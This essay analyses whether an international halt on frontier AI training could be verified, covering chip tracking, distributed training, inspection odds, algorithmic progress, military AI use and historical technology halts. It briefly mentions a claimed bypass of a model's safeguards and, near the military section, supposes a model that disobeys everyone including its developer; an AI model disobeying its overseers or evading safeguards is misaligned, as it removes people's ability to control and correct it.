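A government that wanted to count new AI chips would have few places to visit, because few companies make them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component. TSMC makes the processor on ASML's machines and joins it to the memory. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft treaty, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make all the main processors.

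Chips are also hard to hide in large numbers because they need so much power and cooling. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts for the chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Scher compares one H100's power consumption to an average home's, so a large data centre uses as much power as a town.

### Finding the chips that already exist

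Outsiders can already find many of the big sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 of them, which hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. China's sites are visible too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from cooling equipment, that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has as much computing power as 81,000 H100 chips. Governments also have spy satellites, customs files and the power to demand sales records.

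Small clusters are much harder to track. Scher hopes that most owners are companies that would obey a law requiring them to report their chips, but is unsure whether governments could find the rest. Even if China collected every chip in the country, the United States would want proof, and China would want the same from the United States.

Scher and colleagues argue that old chips will matter even if new ones soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Inspectors who found 99 per cent of them would miss 220,000, which together could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and a half.

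### Telling training from inference

Once the chips are in monitored buildings, inspectors need to know what they are doing. Scher describes three approaches:

- **Reports from the chip.** The chip itself records what kind of work it does. This would be the most detailed method, but the owner may be a government with the skill and motive to tamper with it.
- **Slow connections.** Inspectors limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Large training runs need constant exchange between groups, while inference needs very little.
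- **Repeating a sample.** The owner hands over a record of all the work, and inspectors rerun parts of it elsewhere to see if the results match.

Inspectors would need to rerun only a small sample of the recorded jobs. If 1 per cent of them were false, rerunning 300 chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of exposing at least one. But this works only if the record is complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, still only a schematic design, that would capture all the traffic entering and leaving a cluster so that an owner could not leave jobs out of the record.

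Most of this technology is at a similarly early stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that meters built into chips are still concepts without working prototypes. It also finds almost no published work on governing inference, though inspectors would need to govern it to stop existing models from doing AI research. It predicts that the tools will be ready only shortly before it would be too late to use them.

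Governments could still check a halt even though the verification tools are immature. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that, as a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This needs no new technology, but it would make a halt much more disruptive because people would lose the use of existing models.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer evading a halt could avoid large buildings by splitting a training run among many small clusters. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different data, and after every step the groups share their changes to the model's weights. If a model has 50 billion weights and the change to each takes two bytes, one exchange is 100 gigabytes. Sending that takes 32 seconds at 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which the draft treaty would count linked chips as one cluster. If the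 computation in each step takes ten seconds, the chips would be idle about three-quarters of the time.

Newer methods let each site take many steps before it shares anything. With one exchange every 100 steps, the same chips would be idle only 3 per cent of the time. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better versions. Governments could respond by limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters so large models would not fit, or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

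They could also inspect buildings at random. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a hidden network of 130 clusters, each with 16 chips, that needs two years to finish a training run. About 235,000 sites in the United States use enough electricity to hide one such cluster. If inspectors visit *n* of them at random, the chance that they find at least one cluster is

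1 − (1 − 130/235,000)ⁿ.

This reaches 95 per cent after about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year for two years. Inspectors would have fewer places to search for larger clusters, because fewer than 1,000 sites could hide 2,000 chips.

Inspectors may not need to be so thorough, since they only have to make cheating a bad bet. For that, the chance of detection has to be above

gain/(gain + penalty).

If the penalty is three times the gain, a 25 per cent chance of detection is enough. About 520 visits over the two years would provide that chance. These calculations assume that inspectors recognise a hidden cluster when they see one and that the host country lets them in. A government running the network itself would also know which buildings to close to inspectors.

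### People who talk

Running chips takes electricians, engineers and researchers, any of whom might report a secret project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks, interviews and whistleblowers as highly feasible and available within a year, unlike most of the chip technology. If 200 people knew of a project and each independently had a 2 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure would be 98 per cent. The true chance would be lower because a government would choose loyal people and frighten them, so their decisions would not be independent.

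Interviews would also help enforce limits on research. Barnett argues that so few people can advance the frontier that others would probably notice if many of the best disappeared into a secret programme. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors also look for unfamiliar methods on large clusters, where a company would want to use its secret discoveries. But they would see nothing if the company did both the research and the training on hidden chips.

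### How delay weakens the checks

Scher and colleagues argue that all this becomes harder the longer governments wait. There will be more chips, spread among more owners. They think large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, but expect governments to want them as they grasp what superintelligence could do. The supply chain may also become less concentrated, and better algorithms will let fewer chips do the same work.

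The effect of better algorithms is the easiest to calculate. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the time for a 10²⁴ FLOP task to fall to the 10²² FLOP line, below which the draft treaty requires no monitoring, is

*t* = ln(10²⁴/10²²)/ln *g* = ln 100/ln *g*.

At the historical rate of threefold a year, this gives 4.6/1.1, or about 4.2 years.

Newer estimates of the rate are mostly higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites one of about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Barnett work, measured how quickly developers had reproduced capabilities that others already had.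 It found rates of 16-fold to 60-fold, depending on how it combined the data, and forecast about 20-fold for the following year. A much lower figure comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), whose results Epoch AI converts to 2.23-fold a year.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.23-fold | 5.7 years |
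| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 2 years (14 months to 6.6 years) |
| MIRI | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 18 months (10 months to 6.6 years) |

The highest rates probably overstate what a secret group could do during a halt. They include gains from copying better models, and a halt would end the supply of those models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. In its experiments, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶. If that pattern holds, capping the size of training runs would also slow the efficiency gains that make the cap less effective. But the experiments used tiny models, and Epoch AI warns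 that the paper extrapolates from them across five orders of magnitude.

Nothing limits the rate before a halt begins. If the halt came a year later, governments would have to lower the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to about five at the threefold rate, or to fewer than two at the tenfold rate, to keep the same assurance. After two years at the tenfold rate, the limit would be a sixth of one H100, which is within the range of a gaming graphics card. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, does not cover consumer graphics cards.

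This does not mean that gaming computers will be able to train superintelligence in two years. A secret run at the draft treaty's limit would add little to the models that anyone can already download. A better test is when a small hidden cluster could repeat a much larger run. The largest known, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Sixteen H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. The compute needed to match Grok 4 would fall to that level in 5.7 years at the threefold rate, or 2.7 years at the tenfold rate. Counting from Grok 4's release, the cluster could begin to repeat the run in early 2031 or early 2028. Grok 4 was not the kind of AI that a halt is meant to prevent, so there is some margin beyond those dates, but nobody knows how much.

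### Why escaped chips become more dangerous

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, thinks this is one of the main obstacles to a lasting halt. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that algorithmic research is significantly harder to monitor and prevent than access to chips, so any chips that escape the halt become "increasingly potent" as algorithms improve. Even PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, accepts in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that hardware is easier to trace than software.

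Carlsmith says the effect depends on several quantities, and an example shows which matter most. Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous model with present methods would take 10²⁸ FLOP. A hidden stock of 10,000 H100s can perform about 3×10²⁶ FLOP in a year. The table gives the time until a one-year secret run would be enough to train such a model.

| Hidden chips | Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
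|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 8.6 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 14.2 years | 5.3 years | 2.5 years |

Finding 90% of the hidden chips extends a halt by only a year if algorithms improve tenfold a year, but by more than five years if they improve 1.5-fold a year. Tracking chips and restricting research therefore strengthen each other, and a long halt that relied on tracking chips alone would probably fail.

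Carlsmith adds the condition that whoever holds the escaped chips also has access to the best algorithms. Today much of that knowledge spreads through published papers and staff who change jobs. Under a halt, a secret group would have to steal new methods or invent them with few researchers and few chips for experiments. AI systems that can do research would weaken this protection, especially if anyone could download them.

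PauseAI expects small groups to take at least a decade longer than the big companies to gather enough resources for human-level AI. A company with a million H100s has 62,500 times as many as a group with 16. Better algorithms would make up for that gap in about ten years if efficiency improved threefold a year, but in less than five if it improved tenfold.

### Where the chips are now

The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Most AI computing power is still in a few places. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per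 cent in early 2024.

Chips have therefore become more concentrated by share, but they have spread in number, since the other 29 per cent came to about six million H100-equivalents. The largest sites are also becoming more conspicuous. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the current record holder, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

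China is building a separate supply chain, with SMIC making the processors and CXMT the memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s in 2026, many of them using memory it stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. China is unlikely to build lithography machines that could replace ASML's most advanced ones before 2030. Chinese production is therefore still small and concentrated enough to monitor, but only with Beijing's consent, because the United States and its allies cannot count chips at factories they don't control.

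Smuggling is the clearest evidence that chips already go missing. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. It puts a 90 per cent chance on the true figure being between 290,000 and 1.6 million. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could count only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had probably obtained restricted chips directly.

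These chips are missing from American records, but Chinese records may include them. Selling them is legal in China, so their owners have less reason to hide them from Beijing than from Washington. If China joined a halt and wanted it to work, it could probably find most of the larger groups of chips, but the United States would still have trouble confirming the count. Outside estimates are too rough to help. For most figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of the likely range is about twice the low end, while a secret project might need far less than 1 per cent of the total.

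### Has this marker been passed?

Whether tracking chips can still verify a halt depends on how small a cluster inspectors have to find. For training runs on the scale of today's frontier, the marker has not been passed. These runs need tens of thousands of chips, most of which are in large buildings that foreign governments can see. An agreement between the United States and China could also cover nearly all of the factories that make more chips. But if a halt has to stop every run above 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors probably can't guarantee it now. Sixteen chips could complete a run of that size in two years, and nobody has shown that inspectors could find every cluster that small.

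Barnett does not expect a clear point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, so he recommends acting early. He considers the spread of chips difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, while faults in monitoring equipment can be repaired. The marker is approaching mainly because of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, each year of delay makes a halt as much harder to check as a tenfold increase in hidden chips would.

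The spread of chips may be easier to undo than Barnett's label suggests. Chips wear out after several years, and a secret group would struggle to replace them under a halt that tracked new production. Barnett also suggests fitting new chips with devices that report their location, and renting computing power to small buyers instead of selling them chips. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, a register of new chips that began in January 2027 would cover more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2028. Chips sold before 2027 would still be enough for a lot of secret training, so governments would have to look for those too.

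## Does military use put frontier AI beyond the reach of a halt?

Military use would make a halt harder to verify, because some of the data centres that inspectors would want to visit belong to armed forces and intelligence agencies, which do not let foreigners look around. A government that fights wars with frontier models is also their customer as well as their regulator, and it may refuse to stop the development of something its commanders rely on. How likely it is to refuse depends on whether its armed forces need only the models they already have or a steady supply of better ones.

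### How far American forces rely on frontier models

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to combat, and these became the basis of the AI tools on the military's classified networks, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

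In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo setting out a strategy for an "AI-first" fighting force. Troops must get the latest frontier models within 30 days of public release, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth also ordered the armed services to catalogue their data and open it to AI, according to the memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Singh (2026) objects in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that the strategy takes an AI arms race for granted.

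American forces have already used these models in combat operations. Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped with the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and the attack on Iran, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. In Iran the military also relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had let American forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He was describing the whole system, which grew out of a 2017 project to spot objects in drone video, so it is unclear how much the language models contributed.

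Pentagon leaders have ordered Maven to become a program of record, which would give it a regular place in the defence budget. In May eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, agreed to put frontier AI on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026).

Staff use GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models, for everyday work. It had more than 2 million users in one week in September, equal to about two-thirds of the department's three million people (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Around half a million are "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

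User numbers probably overstate how much the military depends on GenAI.mil. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox. Another official refuses to see staff who have not run their work through AI at least once, so some of the use is compulsory.

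### What is known about China

Much less is public about the Chinese military's use of AI. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and the government has long encouraged civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama, an open-weight model, to answer questions on military subjects. A year later Reuters reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI.

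A halt on training would leave the Chinese military with all the models it has downloaded. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that autonomous drones China showed at a military parade alarmed Pentagon officials. A halt would do little to limit these drones, because drones generally run small, specialised models and most proposals for a halt concern large general-purpose ones.

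China's Communist Party commands the army and has great power over the country's AI companies, so generals and suppliers would find it hard to block a halt that party leaders wanted. But the army's secrecy and discipline would make it hard for Washington to confirm that the army had obeyed.

### Existing models or better ones?

A halt to training better models would not immediately slow Maven, which helps American staff choose targets. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the Pentagon's university, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that AI is becoming part of how forces gather, filter and act on information. If so, removing AI would force commanders to reorganise their work, which gives them a strong reason to resist a ban on using AI but a much weaker reason to resist a ban on training better models.

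Pentagon leaders do want better models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that relying on one company's model had been a mistake, partly because the company might have fallen behind the frontier. The 30-day rule also shows that they want to keep up, but it applies to new models that companies have released. If a halt prevented new releases, the military could follow the rule without doing anything.

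Armed forces need better models mainly because their opponents may get them, and a joint halt would remove that reason. Stanley answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", which is an objection to stopping alone. The military would still lose something in a joint halt, since a better model could plan supply routes more efficiently whatever China did, but that loss would be easier to accept than a military disadvantage.

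The Pentagon also wants AI models trained on classified data. Until recently, AI companies' models could process classified documents but could not be trained on them. The Decoder describes a plan for companies to train copies of their models on classified data in secure data centres, after trials with unclassified data. *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, published by OODA Loop, describes these copies as military versions of existing models.

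Much of this work could continue under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which prohibits post-training only above 10²³ FLOP. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP for each parameter in use and each token (a word or part of a word). For a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, the limit allows

10²³/(6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 170 billion tokens,

or about 25 times the text of the English Wikipedia. That is plenty for teaching a model the contents of an archive. Teaching it new skills by trial and error would use up the allowance much faster, because the model has to generate many failed attempts.

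### What the Anthropic dispute revealed

The Pentagon has already had to give up a frontier model its staff were using. In early 2026 it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and by early March the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the label barred the military from using Claude and defence contractors from using it in government work.

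Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, with different results. In August, a California judge ruled that one version of it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another version, which was based on a different rule. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so it would not carry out national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

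An AI company can therefore refuse the Pentagon and survive. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But a company that objects to a military use can withhold only its own model. After Anthropic refused, eight other companies signed agreements within about two months, so the military still had frontier AI.

The Pentagon could also do without Anthropic, though not immediately. The military reportedly used Claude in the attack on Iran even after Trump's order. By 10 September about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other companies' models, and Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Michael, who had publicly attacked Anthropic, said that troops using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better.

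This suggests that the military depends on having some good model rather than on any particular one. The dispute is weak evidence about a halt, because officials who gave up Claude knew they could replace it with a similar model. Under a halt, they would keep the models they had but lose the prospect of better ones, a loss they have not yet had to accept.

The Pentagon's demand also leaves room for a legal halt. Officials objected to a private company deciding how the military may use a product the military has bought. By asking for "any lawful purpose", they accepted that the law can set limits. If Congress banned large training runs, the Pentagon could not get around the ban by switching to another US supplier. But it could lobby to exempt its own projects, and it would be very hard to persuade China to accept a halt with that exemption.

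### Two models withdrawn in one evening

Other events in 2026 suggest that national security officials could make a halt easier. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with them as an export. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch off both models for everyone.

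Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A script that the programmer Simon Willison was using to message Fable 5 every minute stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026). Anthropic took less than five hours to withdraw a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

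Officials imposed the export controls after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos, according to 9to5Mac, which relayed a report by Axios. They had earlier tried and failed to stop the release. Anthropic argued that the technique was narrow and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same things without the bypass, but it complied before any court considered the matter. Anthropic then added safeguards, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. Access returned the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

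The withdrawal shows that the American government can use existing powers to take a frontier model off the market within hours, against the company's wishes. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who called the order "cartoonish", speculated that some people worried about extinction might welcome it because it could slow AI development.

But the order restricted access to two finished models, and Anthropic's American staff could have gone on training the next one. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he wrote that the models no longer required a licence for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A company that trains a model with its own American employees may not be transferring anything. Export controls might still slow its work by keeping foreign researchers away from its best models,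 but a ban on training would probably need a new law or a different legal power.

The order applied only to Anthropic. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5, and no American export rule could have made a Chinese developer withdraw its own model. Anthropic's withdrawal also lasted only 19 days, whereas the shortest halt campaigners have requested is six months.

The withdrawal also had little effect on the Pentagon, because the government had already barred its own agencies from using Anthropic's models. Officials have not yet shown that they would withdraw a model their own forces relied on. Two weeks later, OpenAI, which does supply the Pentagon, initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations vetted by the government, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI did so under pressure and said this should not become the long-term default. The government could still give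 its own agencies access.

Security agencies are also learning more about models before the public can use them. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that an executive order of 2 June told agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking skills and design a way for developers to voluntarily submit unreleased models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only.

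Officials who test the most capable models would be among the first to notice a dangerous one, and presidents tend to take warnings from their own security agencies seriously. But developers have usually finished training a model by the time they submit it. The rules were also still secret in October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), so foreign governments could not tell how strictly the United States was restraining its own companies.

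Military leaders have their own reasons to fear uncontrolled AI. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk partly because it feared the company might make Claude disobey. A military with that worry should be even more alarmed by a model that disobeys everyone, including its developer. If tests showed that more capable models were harder to control, some generals might support a joint halt for the same reason they want reliable weapons.

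### Computers that inspectors cannot visit

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to a halt than the military's demand for better models, because it would remain even if every government wanted the halt to work. Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon plans to build computing centres of three sizes, some on military land. The largest would train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data.

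The table converts the planned sizes into H100 chips, assuming 100,000 of them draw 130 megawatts and run at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume. Newer chips would run faster on the same power.

| Planned site | Power | H100s it could run | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| National centre | 100 MW or more | 77,000 or more | Under 4 hours |
| Regional centre | 10 MW or more | 7,700 or more | About 36 hours at 10 MW |
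| Mobile unit | Up to 1 MW | Up to 770 | About 15 days at 1 MW |

A 100-megawatt national centre could do as much computing in two and a half months as it took to train xAI's Grok 4. It would be a serious frontier project by 2025 standards, though smaller than the largest company sites.

The mobile units may be even harder to reconcile with a halt. The Pentagon wants them on trucks and ships near the fighting, analysing drone footage and intercepted signals even when cut off from other networks. This work requires only existing models, but the largest units could hold 48 times as many H100s as the draft treaty allows outside monitored sites, and no commander would tell Chinese inspectors where they were. Armed forces could therefore make a halt impossible to verify even if they never sought a better model.

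Negotiators could exempt mobile units that contain only inference chips, or limit how many of these units each country may have. They could also let military sites use existing models if inspectors could confirm from outside that the chips were not working together on training. Each exemption would leave some risk of cheating.

Secrecy would do the most damage if a government moved frontier development into a classified programme. Outsiders could no longer estimate its progress from published models, and staff who revealed a violation could go to prison. The Pentagon has already become less open about ordinary matters. It renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office after Trump ordered that "super" replace "artificial" in official language. The office's website then listed only two of its leaders. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after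 Trump-ordered rebrand* that spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of Maven.

A president could end a secret government programme with a single order instead of having to regulate several competing companies. Tight security might also keep model weights and new training methods from spreading. Although both would help a government stop its own work, neither would help it prove to a rival that it had stopped.

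### What would count as passing this marker?

Military use of AI is too vague a marker, because militaries were using AI years before anyone could have trained today's models. Two narrower events would be better evidence that military use had made it too late for a halt.

| Possible marker | Why a halt might fail | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A government trains a model at or beyond the commercial frontier in a classified programme closed to outside checks | A rival could not confirm that the programme had stopped | The Pentagon has announced suitable centres, but no public evidence shows such a training run in either country |
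| A major weapon or command system needs abilities that no existing model has | A halt would leave forces without a capability they had planned around | No publicly known system in either country |

A classified programme would be the more serious of the two. A government can redesign a weapon or keep an old one in service, but it cannot easily convince a rival that it has closed a secret laboratory. Neither would make a halt permanently impossible, because political leaders could still cancel the programme or admit inspectors.

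The Pentagon still depends on commercial developers for its best models, and Stanley told Congress that it should use their investment rather than compete with them. If governments stopped those developers now, the Pentagon would need chips, researchers and time to continue without them. It would have less catching up to do if its own centres were finished and staffed, so governments would find it easier to agree on rules for military training before the centres are ready.

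The change could come sooner than the construction schedule suggests, because the Pentagon also plans to use companies' existing data centres while it builds its own. Congress could require the Pentagon to report every training run above a set size to its oversight committees. Legislators would then know whether the marker had been passed, but China would still want its own proof.

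## Which large technologies were stopped after people called them unstoppable?

Congress ended the American supersonic transport project eighteen months after President Richard Nixon said, "The supersonic transport is going to be built," in his *Remarks Announcing Decision To Continue Development of the Supersonic Transport* (1969). Nixon thought the question was whether people would fly in American supersonic airliners or in those of other countries. The aircraft's makers and the trade unions also wanted the project to continue.

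Governments and voters have stopped other technologies whose backers called them inevitable or indispensable. Some of the markers proposed for AI were present in these cases, so we can use the cases to test whether a marker makes a halt impossible.

### The American supersonic airliner

President Kennedy committed the federal government to developing an American supersonic airliner in 1963, shortly after the airline Pan American took options on six Concordes, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing together. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's book *Advice and Dissent* (1974), says that people in government and the aircraft industry generally believed supersonic transport was "the next inevitable advance in commercial aviation". Officials seem to have known that the technology was premature, but they thought foreign competition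 left them no choice. Airlines ordered 122 of the American aircraft, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopaedia of Washington State.

Kennedy named three dangers that could justify ending or redirecting the supersonic airliner project: unsolved technical problems, poor economics, and sonic booms that the public would not accept. By 1969 all three had come about. Boeing's design weighed more than twice the original target, and the expected boom had grown with it. The government had tested weaker booms on Oklahoma City residents, eight a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73 per cent of those polled thought they could learn to live with the noise.

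Nixon commissioned two reviews of the American supersonic airliner and went ahead with it even though both were highly unfavourable. Whenever Boeing missed a specification, the Federal Aviation Administration relaxed it. A government that promised to stop AI at a certain level of danger could likewise raise that level once AI reached it.

The campaign against the supersonic aircraft began with a few people. William Shurcliff, who helped run a particle accelerator at Harvard and MIT, co-founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it from home in the evenings. Supporters of the aircraft still won easily in Congress in 1969, but environmental groups then made it an issue in the 1970 elections. The Department of Transportation sent members of Congress a map of the contracts each state could expect. George Eads, a young economist, drew another map showing that nearly every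 state would pay more in taxes than it got back.

In 1970 the House approved funding for the SST by 176 votes to 172, but the Senate rejected it that December. In March 1971 the House voted against the aircraft 215 to 204 and the Senate 51 to 46, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. Nixon had personally lobbied senators, but 17 Republicans, more than a third of his party in the Senate, voted against him (Time's *How the SST Died*). Primack and von Hippel conclude that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had more important uses for the money, although the aircraft's noise had attracted public attention.

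The US government had spent nearly $1 billion, or about $8 billion at today's prices, on a supersonic airliner by the time the project was cancelled. The cancellation put 7,500 people out of work during a slump in the aircraft industry. Britain, France and the Soviet Union continued with their own supersonic airliners but gained little. The Soviet Tu-144 stopped carrying passengers in 1978, and airlines flew only 14 Concordes and stopped in 2003. No American supersonic airliner has yet carried passengers, although the company Boom hopes to start a service around 2029.

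### A finished power station that Austria never switched on

Austria's government decided in 1971 to build a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna. The company behind it ran a television advertisement promising that nuclear power would prevent power cuts and protect the country from extortion by oil suppliers, according to *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, by the House of Austrian History museum (hdgö). Builders completed the plant in 1978 for 8 billion schillings, and Austria intended it to be the first of six, according to Meadows (1987).

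Protests had been growing since the mid-1970s. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, wanted to start the plant but could not get the conservative opposition to share the responsibility. He therefore called a referendum and said he was sure of a clear majority, according to *Anti-nuclear Movement in Austria*, on the activist website Nuclear Heritage Network. The state-owned utilities spent 30 million schillings on the campaign.

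On 5 November 1978, 50.47 per cent of Austrian voters rejected the Zwentendorf nuclear plant. The margin was about 30,000 votes, according to hdgö's *1974–1978*, so the plant would have opened if 15,000 people had switched sides. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky probably contributed to the defeat by hinting that he might resign if he lost. *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* (Kirchhof, 2020), a collection of national histories, suggests that some conservatives who favoured nuclear power voted no to get rid of him. Turnout was 64 per cent, against more than 90 per cent in general elections, because many of Kreisky's supporters stayed at home.

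A month later parliament unanimously banned nuclear power. Reversing the ban would take a two-thirds majority and another referendum. Kreisky and his successor nevertheless looked for ways to start the plant, and its owners kept it ready for several years. The last attempt in parliament failed in 1985, and the owners began selling the fuel and parts. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 destroyed most of the remaining support for nuclear power, and Austria wrote the ban into its constitution in 1999. By then the plant had cost 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, without producing any electricity.

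### Germany closes a working industry

In 1975 Hans Filbinger, the premier of the West German state of Baden-Württemberg, said the lights would start going out by the end of the decade without a nuclear power station at Wyhl. Local winegrowers and other protesters occupied the site for months. The plant was never built, and the blackouts he predicted did not happen.

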